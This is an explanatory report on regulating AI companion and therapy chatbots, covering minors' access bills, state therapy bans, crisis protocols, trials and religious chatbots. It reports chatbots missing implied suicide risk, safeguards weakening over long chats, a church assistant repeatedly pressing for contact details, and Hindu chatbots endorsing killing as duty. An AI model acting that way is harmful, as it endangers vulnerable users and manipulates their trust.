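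A better reply in favor of a ban is that companion apps are designed to create attachment. Filters may stop a chatbot from discussing methods of suicide, but a safeguard that kept a lonely boy from becoming attached to his simulated girlfriend would remove most of the product. This reply is convincing for apps that sell a partner or best friend. It is much weaker for a chatbot that helps a teenager write stories, or for a general assistant that she sometimes confides in, because those products would still be useful without the attachment.

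### Whether exclusion can be enforced

Operators make mistakes when they try to identify which users are minors. The GUARD Act would avoid some of these mistakes by requiring every user of a companion to prove that they are an adult. The amended text, published in Bill Sponsor's *GUARD Act* (2025), would require operators to freeze existing companion accounts until their owners prove they are adults, and to check them again periodically. A birth date alone would not be enough. Each violation could cost an operator up to $250,000.

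Keeping minors out shifts the burden to adults, who must have their age checked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects that millions of Americans lack current government identification or an account at a major bank, and that others will give up a service rather than link it to their identity. The bill may be less strict than EFF fears, because it also accepts "any other commercially reasonable method" of determining that a user is an adult, which might include estimating age from a photo. But an operator facing a large fine has good reason to require a document rather than rely on an estimate.

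A teenager kept off companion chatbots might also use her brother's account, a general assistant, or one of the many pornographic chatbots run by smaller companies. *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, describes these pornographic chatbots as growing in popularity.

A ban could reduce total harm even if some teenagers got around it. Suppose 80 of every 100 teenage users gave up companions and the other 20 moved to apps with weaker safeguards. Total harm would fall as long as those apps were less than five times as dangerous as the ones they replaced. If half of the teenagers moved, apps twice as dangerous would be enough to cancel the gain. Nobody has measured how many teenagers would move or how much more dangerous the new apps would be, and the teenagers most determined to get around a ban may be the ones who are already dependent on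 companions.

Courts might block enforcement of the GUARD Act altogether. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids' Best Interests on AI Companions* (Ambrose, 2026) argues that the bill is unlikely to survive a First Amendment challenge because it restricts a wide range of speech based on its content. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, but that case concerned material that states may keep from minors. Most of what teenagers discuss with companions doesn't fall into that category, so the ruling gives the GUARD Act only limited support.

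### What minors would lose

Ambrose, who writes for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank, says that young people use companions for advice, social practice and fun, and that most don't mistake them for friends. A ban would deny the choice to both families in EFF's examples. One family thinks a chatbot helps an isolated teenager practise talking to people. In the other, a parent on military deployment sets up an AI storyteller for a young child.

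Nobody has measured most of these benefits in minors, and the relief that adults and students got in the trials described earlier was often brief. Many of the other benefits don't require a companion chatbot, since a teenager can write fiction with friends or get advice from a general assistant. But some teenagers have no friends to write with, and they may be both the most likely to benefit from a companion and the most likely to become dependent on it.

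The large surveys described earlier asked teenagers how they used companions but not whether the law should keep them off. Other research suggests their answers might be mixed. Some of the young people in the Reddit study wanted to quit but struggled to. Researchers writing in The Week, whose study appeared at a 2026 conference on human-computer interaction, emphasise how creatively young people used Character.AI, where many made their own characters. They argue that Character.AI's ban stopped playful and expressive experiments as well as removing a possible danger.

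A ban also replaces parents' judgment with the government's. Ambrose objects that the GUARD Act has no provision for parental consent and would treat a 13-year-old and a 16-year-old the same. Ambrose wants lawmakers to encourage better parental controls, fund research, and set targeted rules for dangers such as conversations about suicide instead. But parental controls depend on parents knowing what their children use, and the Pew figures suggest that many do not. State legislators have been reluctant to rely on consent. Public Citizen's tracker includes a dozen bills that would have let parents override limits on manipulative features, and none had become law by late June 2026.

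The evidence for excluding minors from apps that sell romance or sex is stronger than the evidence for excluding them from every chatbot with a personality. Romantic and sexual apps sell attachment itself, and minors can get much of the benefit elsewhere. Safeguards have more room to reduce harm in other chatbots, and minors would lose more from a ban on those.

### Character.AI's closure and Anthropic's age limit

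On 29 October 2025 Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chats for users under 18 by 25 November (Nolan, 2025, *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits*). The company apologised to these users. BusinessGhana's *Character AI is ending its chatbot experience for kids* quotes its statement that most of them used the app for creative purposes "within the bounds of our content rules". ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* reports that the company began with minors in the United States and later extended the change to other countries.

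The company left minors some access to the app and introduced Stories, in which a teenager picks characters and a genre, then makes choices as the plot unfolds. YPulse's *Character.AI shut down open chats for teens* reports that safety advocates were sceptical. Stories is still a useful example of a middle course, because it keeps some of the creative play but gives a user little chance to confide in a character every night.

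Child safety advocates praised the closure, but Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Age Limit Sparks Doubt It Will Solve Chatbot Issues* (2025) reported questions about how the company would identify minors. Teenagers who already depended on the chatbots had less than four weeks to prepare for losing them. Little is known about the closure's effects. No published data show how many teenagers stayed by posing as adults, moved to other apps, or spent more time with friends. A survey of the same teenagers before and after the closure could have tested several of the claims behind a ban, but none seems to have appeared.

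Anthropic requires users of its Claude apps to be at least 18, although it does not market Claude as a companion. If a user says in a conversation that they are younger, software flags the account for review, and Anthropic disables accounts that it confirms belong to minors. Minors who never mention their age are harder to find. The age limit covers only Anthropic's own apps, and other businesses may build products for minors on its models if they add safeguards.

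Anthropic's rule is broader than Character.AI's because it also denies minors help with homework. They can easily get that help from ChatGPT, which accepts users aged 13 and over. If every developer adopted Anthropic's rule, minors would lose much more.

### Why Newsom vetoed AB 1064

In October 2025 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 243 and vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064. AB 1064 would have barred operators from offering a companion chatbot to a child unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, such as encouraging self-harm or engaging in sexual conversation. Newsom supported the bill's aim but thought its restrictions were so broad that they might unintentionally keep minors off these products completely. He also argued that adolescents need to learn how to use AI safely, and promised to work on another bill in 2026.

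Public Citizen classes AB 1064 as a limit on manipulative features. That fairly describes what the bill listed, but Newsom's reading of its effect was also reasonable, because a cautious operator that couldn't be sure of passing the bill's test would have shut minors out.

The 2026 law, SB 1119, addresses this objection by holding operators to a standard of reasonable measures. They can serve minors without guaranteeing perfection, so any that exclude minors do so by choice.

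### The GUARD Act and its rivals in Congress

The GUARD Act that Hawley introduced in October 2025 required age checks for every AI chatbot, and EFF warned that it could cover search engines that use AI. The amended version requires them only for "AI companions", which it defines as chatbots that simulate a sustained relationship or emotional interaction. A chatbot can meet this definition by persistently suggesting affection for the user or engaging with the user's "emotional disclosures", or by having a lasting persona and presenting itself as a sentient being, fictional character or social entity.

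The wording on emotional disclosures could still cover a general assistant that comforts a boy after a break-up. Its operator might then have to exclude minors or train the assistant to avoid such conversations. EFF worries that the definition could also cover customer service chatbots that respond sympathetically to frustrated customers. But the bill excludes chatbots that can't discuss anything beyond a narrow purpose, which should exempt many customer service chatbots.

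The bill has nineteen cosponsors from both parties. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it unanimously on 30 April 2026, according to Senator Hawley's office (*Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee*, 2026). Representatives Valerie Foushee and Blake Moore introduced a House version the same day, according to Foushee's office (*Reps. Foushee, Moore Introduce Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Companion Chatbots*, 2026). In early September, a supporters' campaign page, *AI Tech Can Leave Children Vulnerable*, still described the Senate bill as awaiting action by the full chamber.

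The other bills would let minors use chatbots under conditions. As introduced, the CHATBOT Act, by Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, would require verifiable parental consent before a minor could open an account, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *CHATBOT Act One Pager* (2026). "Family accounts" would let parents supervise the minor's use. EFF opposes this bill too, because it would impose one system of parental monitoring on families that handle AI in different ways.

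Senator Edward Markey's Youth AI Privacy Act would limit manipulative features, ban advertising to minors through chatbots and restrict how long companies keep memories of minors' conversations. During the committee's debate, Cruz argued that parents should be able to allow longer memory, for example for language learning, while Senator Maria Cantwell thought unlimited memory was too risky (Liu, 2026, *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online*). The committee removed users' right to sue from the bill, according to EPIC's *Senate Commerce Committee Advances Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026).

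The House has passed only a milder measure, the KIDS Act, which would require chatbots to tell minors that they are AI and to offer crisis resources when a user raises suicide. Providers would also need "reasonable policies" on matters such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs, according to the Congressional Research Service.

Two further bills combine parental settings with limits on chatbot conduct. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (Office of Senator Curtis, 2026) would also require annual independent audits. The bill described in *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (News 12, 2026) would forbid romantic interaction with children.

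| Bill | Main approach to minors | Latest step found |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act (S. 3062) | Exclusion from AI companions | Awaiting a Senate vote, early September 2026 |
| CHATBOT Act (S. 4407) | Parental consent and supervision | Sent to the full Senate, 5 August 2026 |
| Youth AI Privacy Act (S. 4199) | Limits on design, advertising and data | Sent to the full Senate, 5 August 2026 |
| KIDS Act (H.R. 7757) | Disclosure, crisis resources and safety policies | Passed the House, 29 June 2026 |
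| SAFE KIDS Act | Conduct rules, parental settings and audits | Some ideas added to the CHATBOT Act, August 2026 |
| Kim–Husted bill | Parental safeguards and no romantic interaction | Introduced, July 2026 |

Protecting children has broad support, but the House and Senate have not agreed on a single law. PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) attributes the impasse partly to a general duty for online platforms to protect children, which the Senate wants and the House left out. The chambers also have to settle whether federal law should override state AI laws. According to Axios's *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026), the White House was also divided over how far to go.

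The GUARD Act would leave in place state laws that are at least as protective. But if minors could no longer use companion chatbots, state limits on what companions say to them would matter mainly for chatbots outside the federal definition.

### Australia, the United Kingdom and the European Parliament

Australia restricts access according to content. Industry codes registered by its online safety regulator, eSafety, took effect for AI companions in March 2026. They require operators to keep minors away from sexually explicit conversation and material that encourages self-harm or disordered eating, and to check ages where a chatbot can produce restricted material. The codes address dangerous content more directly than dependence, so an operator whose companion reliably avoids such content can still admit a 14-year-old, even if she becomes deeply attached to the companion.

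The United Kingdom has considered both approaches. Its Online Safety Act covers some chatbots but not others, depending partly on whether they search the web or let users share content with each other. In February 2026 the government said it planned to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would do little about a companion chatbot that tries to keep users from leaving but produces nothing illegal. In March 2026 the government opened a consultation on children's lives online, which included possible restrictions on their use of chatbots.

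The European Parliament came closer to the GUARD Act in a resolution of November 2025, which called for an EU-wide minimum age of 16 for AI companions, social media and video-sharing platforms. Children aged 13 to 15 could use them with a parent's consent, and 16- and 17-year-olds could decide for themselves. The GUARD Act allows neither option. The resolution passed by 483 votes to 92 but has no legal force, because only the European Commission can normally propose EU laws.

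## Mental health advice and crisis protocols

*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports a study in which nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for emotional support, coping advice or other help with mental health. Among users in severe psychological distress, the share was almost half. Pew's figure of 10% is lower partly because it is a share of all adults, including those who never use chatbots.

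The rules treat four kinds of help differently. Emotional support is comfort, such as sympathy after a bad day. Mental health information is general, like a leaflet on depression. Therapy aims to diagnose or treat a particular person. Crisis response is what an operator does when a user may be about to harm themselves.

### From a bad day to a crisis

Suppose a 16-year-old boy tells a chatbot that his coach dropped him from the football team and that he feels worthless. The chatbot replies that this sounds painful and asks what happened. California allows this kind of emotional support as long as the chatbot doesn't encourage him to rely on it.

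He then asks what the symptoms of depression are, and the chatbot lists the common ones. The list is information, and the therapy laws in Illinois and Nevada exempt self-help material that does not claim to be professional care.

Next he asks whether he has depression and how to get rid of it. If the chatbot asks about his sleep and appetite, tells him he is moderately depressed and sets exercises to review every evening, it is doing a therapist's work. Several states forbid companies to offer therapy by chatbot.

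Finally he writes that his family would be better off without him. The operator now has a legal duty to respond, at least by referring him to a crisis service.

The whole exchange might take ten minutes in one app. Most therapy laws apply based on what a company offers or claims to offer, which avoids the need to classify each reply. Crisis rules depend much more on what the user says.

### What the therapy laws forbid

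Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's ban on AI therapy on 1 August 2025, according to the state licensing department (IDFPR) in *Gov. Pritzker Signs Legislation Prohibiting AI Therapy in Illinois* (2025). The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* allows only licensed professionals to provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

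The Act defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" a person's mental or behavioural health. "Improve" is broad, since a chatbot that cheers up a lonely man has arguably improved his mental health. The Act also counts empathy and reassurance as "therapeutic communication", but only in a clinical or professional setting, and it uses that term to restrict therapists' use of AI. The more natural reading is that the Act lets a general assistant comfort people but bars companies from selling a chatbot as a treatment for anxiety.

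Illinois therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes. If they record or transcribe a session for AI to process, they need the client's written consent. They may not let AI conduct therapeutic conversations with clients or detect clients' emotions. A therapist therefore can't give a client a supervised chatbot to practise with between sessions, although the client can still use ChatGPT unsupervised.

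The Nevada Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 406* (2025) restricts both what AI providers may claim and what their systems may do, though people often describe it as only a ban on claims. Providers may not suggest, even implicitly, that an AI system can deliver professional mental health care or that one of its characters is a therapist. The law also bans systems "specifically programmed" to provide a service that would count as professional care if a person provided it. The maximum penalty is $15,000 per violation. Public schools may not use AI to do the mental health work of a school counsellor.

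A general assistant probably isn't "specifically programmed" for therapy, but a role-play app that publishes a character called "Your Therapist" faces more legal risk. If a user created the character, the company could argue that it did not knowingly program the claim to be a therapist, but that argument weakens once someone has reported the character.

Utah allows therapy chatbots but regulates how their suppliers deal with users. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (2025) covers generative chatbots that hold conversations like those with a therapist, if the supplier claims, or a reasonable person would believe, that they can provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. The law does not cover apps that only play scripted meditations.

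According to AGORA's *Utah HB 452 (Artificial Intelligence Amendments 2025)* (2025), the chatbot must disclose that it is AI before first use, after a gap of seven days and whenever the user asks. Suppliers may not sell users' messages or identifiable health information, and may share them only under narrow exceptions. They may show labelled advertisements but may not use what a user has typed to choose which products to advertise. For example, they may not show a man an advertisement for sleeping pills because he described his insomnia. Fines reach $2,500 per violation, but a supplier that keeps a sufficiently detailed policy has a defence.

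Most of the 2026 laws resemble those of Illinois or Nevada. Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. Tobey and colleagues also place Delaware among the states with mental health chatbot laws, but the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 24 of the Delaware Code* (2026) covers only medicine and nursing. It bars AI from holding licences in those fields or using titles such as "doctor" and "nurse". A chatbot therefore could not use "Dr." in its name, but it could apparently call itself a therapist.

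| State | Main rule | In force |
|---|---|---|
| Utah | Disclosure, privacy and advertising duties | 7 May 2025 |
| Nevada | No claims to provide care and no systems programmed to provide it | 1 July 2025 |
| Illinois | No therapy except by licensed professionals | August 2025 |
| Delaware | No medical or nursing licences or titles for AI | Approved 23 April 2026 |
| Vermont | No AI mental health services without a professional, except in approved studies | 17 June 2026 |
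| Rhode Island | No therapy except by licensed professionals, with an exemption for federally cleared tools | June 2026 or January 2027 (sources differ) |
| Tennessee | No claims that AI can act as a mental health professional | 1 July 2026 |
| Maine | No therapy except by licensed professionals, with research and federal exceptions | July 2026 |
| Colorado | No AI therapy chatbots, and limits on professionals' use | 12 August 2026 |
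| Missouri | No advertising of AI as able to provide therapy or diagnosis | 28 August 2026 |

Tennessee's law is less than a page long, but LexBlog (2026) notes that it lets private parties sue. Missouri's clause is in a large health bill, which Ungovr's *Missouri* (2026) described before Governor Mike Kehoe signed it. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* finds a similar ban on claims in Nebraska's companion law. Tobey and colleagues note that Colorado's companion law extends the ban to other professionals, including dietitians and lawyers.

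Maine's governor signed the state's ban on 13 April, according to the Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Orrick's *Maine* gives 14 July as the effective date, but Becker's gives 29 July. For Rhode Island, Becker's gives 1 January 2027, but Orrick's *Rhode Island* gives 22 June 2026, which fits the bill's statement that it would take effect on passage.

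Rhode Island's amended bill, the *Oversight of Artificial Intelligence Technology in Mental Health Care Act* (Rhode Island General Assembly, 2026), gives therapists more freedom than Illinois does. AI may communicate with a client if a professional has already agreed to treat that client, the client consents, and the professional keeps overseeing the treatment. Therapists may also discuss a chatbot that a client has started using independently. That is sensible, because a therapist who doesn't know about a client's chatbot conversations can't tell whether they are helping.

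Vermont's definition is narrower than Illinois's in one respect. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) defines mental health services as those delivered through "therapeutic communications and therapeutic decisions". A therapeutic decision means a final clinical judgment about diagnosis or treatment. An operator could argue that the ban doesn't cover a chatbot that reassures an anxious user but never makes such a judgment.

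Reason Foundation's *Nevada's ban on AI therapists highlights regulation based on fear* argues that the state may deny residents a safe and effective new treatment. Sponsors of a Colorado bill answered a similar argument against it by calling chatbots "biased, unlicensed tools", according to Capitol Releases. Both positions depend on whether a particular chatbot works. The bans in Illinois and Nevada make no exception for products that have succeeded in trials, and they do little about the general assistants that people in distress already use.

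### The federal regulator and the psychologists

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device when its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. The agency generally does not regulate low-risk general wellness products, such as an app for everyday stress. A company can therefore often avoid FDA regulation by marketing its app as a way to feel calmer rather than as a treatment for anxiety disorder.

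On 6 November 2025 the FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee discussed mental health devices that use generative AI. The agency had not yet authorised any, and the committee's advice does not bind it. The Woebot app, one of the oldest therapy chatbots, had shut down a few months earlier. Its founder, Alison Darcy, attributed the closure largely to the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements.

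Several state exceptions depend on the FDA. From July 2027, SB 1119 will require reasonable measures to stop companion chatbots from trying to diagnose or treat a child's physical, mental or behavioural health, according to the text on GovBuddy. It exempts chatbots that are designed for that purpose and regulated both as medical devices and under HIPAA, the federal health privacy law. In Vermont, a professional may use an FDA-authorised product with a patient only if the professional prescribes or recommends it. These exceptions will be of little use to families until authorised products exist.

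In November 2025, the American Psychological Association (APA) issued a health advisory telling people not to rely on chatbots and wellness apps for psychological treatment, because the evidence and regulation were inadequate. It also asked developers to guard against unhealthy dependence. The APA's June 2025 advisory on adolescents had already called for limits on simulated relationships. The APA represents psychologists, so it has an interest in who provides therapy, but the trials so far support its caution.

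### Trials of chatbots built for therapy

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, tested Therabot, a chatbot developed by a team at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 of them to four weeks of access and the other 104 to a waiting list.

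Depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression. Anxiety symptoms fell by 31% and concerns about weight and body image by 19% in the corresponding groups. These are changes from the users' starting scores, so they include improvement that would have happened without Therabot. But Therabot users also improved more than people on the waiting list, which is good evidence that access helped.

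The trial can't show that Therabot matches a therapist, because the comparison group was on a waiting list and nobody in it saw a therapist as part of the trial. People on a waiting list also know they are getting nothing, which can make any treatment look better. Staff reviewed Therabot's messages and could step in, a safeguard that would be expensive for a product with millions of users.

Participants used Therabot for about six hours on average and rated their bond with it about as highly as patients rate their bond with human therapists. A good bond usually predicts a better result in therapy, but in a companion app it might be the start of dependence. Telling the two apart requires knowing whether users need the program less over time, which a trial lasting a few weeks can't establish.

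In an older trial of a simpler program, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) randomly assigned 70 young adults to two weeks with Woebot, which chose from prepared replies, or to an e-book on depression. Depression symptoms fell among Woebot's users but not among the e-book group. Neither trial provides much evidence about ChatGPT or Replika, which were not designed as treatments.

### The steps of a crisis protocol

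All twelve states with companion chatbot laws require operators to maintain a crisis protocol. Tobey and colleagues note that the laws usually make this a condition of offering the chatbot. California's SB 243 requires operators to maintain a protocol for users of every age and to publish it. SB 1119 requires further steps for children starting in July 2027.

**Detection.** To recognise a user in danger, an operator can search for phrases or use a second model to judge the conversation. Detection is difficult because "this exam is killing me" is usually a figure of speech, and a suicidal user may never mention suicide. Connecticut and Rhode Island also want operators to look for risks of harm to others, and Georgia and Washington for self-harm related to eating disorders, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

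OpenAI estimated in its October 2025 post that 0.05% of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users that month, so the 0.15% mentioned earlier, whose conversations contain explicit signs of suicidal planning, would be about 1.2 million people.

As with age prediction, false alarms are common because the detector is looking for something rare. Among a million users, 1,500 would have such a conversation. A hypothetical detector that caught 95% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,425 people at risk and 9,985 who were not, so about seven of every eight alarms would be false. That is tolerable if an alarm only triggers a message with a helpline number, but much less so if it triggers a call to someone's parents.

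For detection, Hawaii requires "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation. California's SB 243 uses the same phrase in its section on reporting. The phrase does not set a maximum number of missed cases. An operator could base its method on a well-tested questionnaire, but those questionnaires rely on answers to fixed questions, whereas a chatbot has to interpret whatever the user writes.

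**Referral.** California requires operators to refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line. The main U.S. service is 988, the Suicide & Crisis Lifeline. Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation Chart* (2026) notes that, from July 2027, operators must also report their protocols to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention each year.

**Escalation.** A single referral may not be enough for someone who ignores it and keeps talking about dying. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require an escalation procedure for repeated or severe signs. Oregon also requires operators to use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what more the chatbot should do when a user continues after receiving crisis resources. An operator in Oregon would find it hard to defend a chatbot that only sent the boy in the example the same number again when he came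 back the next night with the same thoughts.

California's rule for children is narrower, applying when the operator determines that there is a "credible and imminent threat" of suicide or self-harm. The operator must then notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, give the child a quick way to reach 988 or a similar service directly from the app or device, or do both.

Oregon's rule is better suited to a danger that builds over days, because it depends on whether the user continues, not on an immediate threat. California's is easier to check, because an inspector can see whether a button works but would have to judge whether an intervention reflects good clinical practice. Nobody has yet compared the results, and Oregon's law doesn't take effect until 2027.

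**Notice to a parent.** A California operator that chooses to notify a parent must do so as soon as practicable, but only if the notice does not risk a threat of serious harm to the child. It must tell the child that it is notifying the parent. It must also tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent could be notified.

The duty is stricter once harm has occurred. An operator that knows a child has died or seriously harmed himself based on his conversations with the chatbot must notify a parent if practicable. That clause omits the exception for a child whom the notice might endanger, though an operator could perhaps argue that a dangerous notice is not practicable.

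**Preservation of records.** After notifying a parent of an imminent threat, or learning of a death or serious self-harm, the operator must keep the relevant conversations in an exportable form for at least three years. It may not delete the child's account during that time. A family or an investigator can use the records to see what the chatbot said. But this clause apparently doesn't require an operator to keep the conversation if it offers the 988 connection and never learns of any harm, so some near misses may leave no record.

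### How chatbots respond to suicidal users

In *Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment*, McBain and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each of 30 questions about suicide 100 times. Thirteen clinicians had rated how risky a direct answer to each question would be. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the questions with very low risk and never directly answered those with very high risk. For the questions in between, their decisions about whether to answer directly did not reliably follow the clinicians' ratings.

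Each of those questions was asked on its own, so the test resembles only the last message in the boy's conversation. *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (Moore, Grabb and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models noticed danger that a user had only implied. In one case, a user mentioned losing a job and then asked about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots, including one sold for therapy, expressed sympathy and answered the question.

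OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, when Adam Raine's parents sued the company, that its safeguards could become less reliable as a conversation grew longer. That November, testers from Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab posed as teenagers and found that ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI often handled an explicit statement about suicide well but missed warning signs scattered through a longer exchange.

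OpenAI reported in an October post that the updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted in 91% of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI had selected these conversations because they were hard, so 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. It also put the model's reliability in long conversations at over 95%.

The 91% is also a score against OpenAI's own standard, and the clinicians who helped assess the answers agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so some failures are a matter of professional judgment. Developers have since replaced all the models in these tests, which makes the individual scores less useful than the method. A test that sends one alarming message can't show whether a companion will detect repeated hints spread over several days.

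### When helping and dependence pull apart

An operator worried about liability could program its chatbot to give the 988 number and end the conversation. A boy who had told nobody else would then be cut off just as he admitted how bad things were. The crisis clauses don't require the chatbot to stop talking. California's requires a referral, and a chatbot can make one and continue the conversation while he decides whether to call.

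If a conversation with a chatbot helps, the user has a reason to return the next night. *The AI Chatbots That Tech Companies Are Aggressively Pushing* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes a paper in *JMIR Mental Health* that links emotional relationships with chatbots to both short-term relief from loneliness and "addiction-like attachment". The paper draws on existing research and doesn't establish how often relief turns into attachment.

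The chatbot could probably best reduce this conflict by using his trust to involve someone else. It could ask who already knows, help him write a message to his sister, and ask the next day whether he sent it. To follow up, the chatbot would have to remember the conversation, which California permits for a child's safety but New York's 2026 law might not. Nobody has tested whether this kind of reply leads to less dependence than a referral alone.

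There is a strong reason to tell parents that their child may be suicidal, because they can remove dangerous objects from the house, stay with him and take him to hospital, which a chatbot cannot do. But a child may be suicidal because a parent beats him, or because he is gay and expects his parents to throw him out. California's safety exception is meant for such children, yet the operator knows only what the child has typed, and he may not have mentioned these problems at home.

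The required warning that the app may alert parents could also lead a child to say less, or to move to an app where his account isn't linked to theirs. Keeping the alert secret would be worse, because he would find out when a parent responded to it, and he might never confide in the chatbot or that parent again. The 988 connection avoids both problems but leaves a child in crisis to make the call. Where telling a parent seems safe, an operator could do so and offer the connection as well, since California requires "at least one" of the two.

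## What happens when people seek spiritual guidance from chatbots

Some people who tell a chatbot about their guilt or grief want a religious answer. They may use a general assistant such as ChatGPT or a chatbot built to give religious guidance. Nobody has a good count of these users. *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, by Zheng, Law and colleagues, refers to "millions" of people using chatbots framed as spiritual guides or deities, but that figure comes from press reports. Adam Fenton and Chris Shannahan, two Coventry University researchers, write in Asia Times that there are no official statistics.

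### From explaining a religion to speaking as a god

Suppose a man feels guilty about moving his mother into a care home. A chatbot could answer him in any of four roles.

A chatbot could explain what a religion teaches, such as what Catholic texts say about honouring one's parents. Justin, a chatbot from the California group Catholic Answers, does this as a "lay theologian". Fenton and Shannahan report that it gets "tens of thousands" of questions a day. The main concern in this role is accuracy. The creator of Magisterium AI, another Catholic chatbot, says his company couldn't fully align commercial models with church teaching and decided to train its own. Chatbots have similar trouble with other traditions. *JaleesBench* (2026), which tests whether AI assistants are good spiritual company, cites an earlier test in which the best model scored only 66.5% for agreement with consensus Sunni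 principles.

It could also advise him within a tradition, by suggesting a practice or telling him how a believer in his position should act. The Indian guru Jaggi Vasudev, known as Sadhguru, has an app called Miracle of the Mind with an AI feature that uses a database of his teachings to answer questions. ABC News' *Need spiritual guidance?* (2026) describes this app and "Digital Deepak", which draws on decades of talks and writings by the self-help author Deepak Chopra.

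A chatbot that speaks as a cleric could tell the man, as his priest or rabbi, that he has done nothing wrong. The Jewish website Aish offers a chatbot version of Rabbi Nechemia Coopersmith. The Redeemed Christian Church of God, founded in Nigeria, has "Apostle Stephen", a website assistant with a religious title. When Fenton asked it about churches in Coventry, it kept asking for his name, email address and phone number. It then led him through a prayer for salvation and asked for those details again. AI-generated religious teachers also have large online audiences, although listening to a preacher is different from asking one for personal guidance. The headline of *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI* (Anis, 2026) puts those audiences in the millions.

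Catholic Answers launched the chatbot Justin in 2024 as "Father Justin", dressed as a priest, and it heard confessions and offered absolution. People complained about its answers, including one that reportedly approved of baptising babies with Gatorade. Zheng and colleagues note that it lost its clerical title within two days.

Finally, a chatbot could speak as a god and forgive the man itself. GitaGPT, a free service, uses avatars of the Hindu god Krishna to give advice based on the Bhagavad Gita. Its founder, Vikas Sahu, told ABC News that he gets hundreds of messages about how helpful it is. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that several Hindu chatbots had told users that killing someone is acceptable if it is one's duty. Fenton and Shannahan sometimes got similar answers when they tried such chatbots.

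The same language model can play all four roles, and a user can change its role with one question. For example, the man might read the chatbot's explanation of the commandment to honour his parents and then ask, "so am I forgiven?" If the chatbot answers "yes", it has moved from teaching to acting as a priest.

### Why people might come to depend on a spiritual chatbot

A user who has trusted Krishna since childhood can extend that trust to a chatbot that speaks as Krishna. Sahu trusts GitaGPT for this reason. "How could Krishna steer anyone wrong?" he asked. A user who believes this has little reason to check the advice with anybody else, and could rely too heavily on the chatbot's judgment even if they use it for only five minutes a day.

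Confession may also draw people back to a chatbot. A man who admits something shameful and is told that God forgives him is likely to feel relieved, and he can confess again at any hour if the doubt returns. A priest who heard the same confession every night would eventually ask what was behind it, but a chatbot may reassure him each time. The preference shift in the MIT and OpenAI trial is indirect evidence for this, though the trial didn't test confession or religious advice.

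Chatbots are also available when human clergy are asleep, travelling or busy with other people. A bereaved woman in Chennai told ABC News that "AI is accessible anytime", whereas even the compassionate guru her family eventually found "only has limited time". Researchers have not yet tested how this availability affects people's dependence on chatbots.

A human adviser usually belongs to an institution. If a priest told a man to stop seeing his family, other parishioners might notice, and the bishop could remove the priest. When a chatbot gives advice in a private conversation, there may be no one else to see it. The chatbot Father Justin lost its title quickly, in part because people published its mistakes. Liz Bucar, a religion professor at Northeastern University, says that scripture "needs a community and a context that interprets it".

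Fenton and Shannahan interviewed 28 religious leaders in the UK and heard many such worries. Simon Cross, who advises the Church of England on AI, told them that a close relationship with software that imitates spirituality is "profoundly destructive to human beings". Most of the leaders thought growing dependence on automation, along with a breakdown of in-person relationships and other pressures, could increase mental health problems. These leaders know their congregations, but their institutions compete with the chatbots, and the interviews didn't measure anyone's dependence.

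### Who asks AI for moral advice

The best measurements so far concern moral advice. Zheng and colleagues, a team led from Boston College, surveyed 348 US adults in March 2025 and another 347 that September. They asked how often people prayed, attended services, and sought moral advice from a chatbot.

In both surveys, people who practiced their religion more also tended to seek moral advice from chatbots more. The correlation was 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second, a modest link that accounts for about a tenth of the variation between people. It remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

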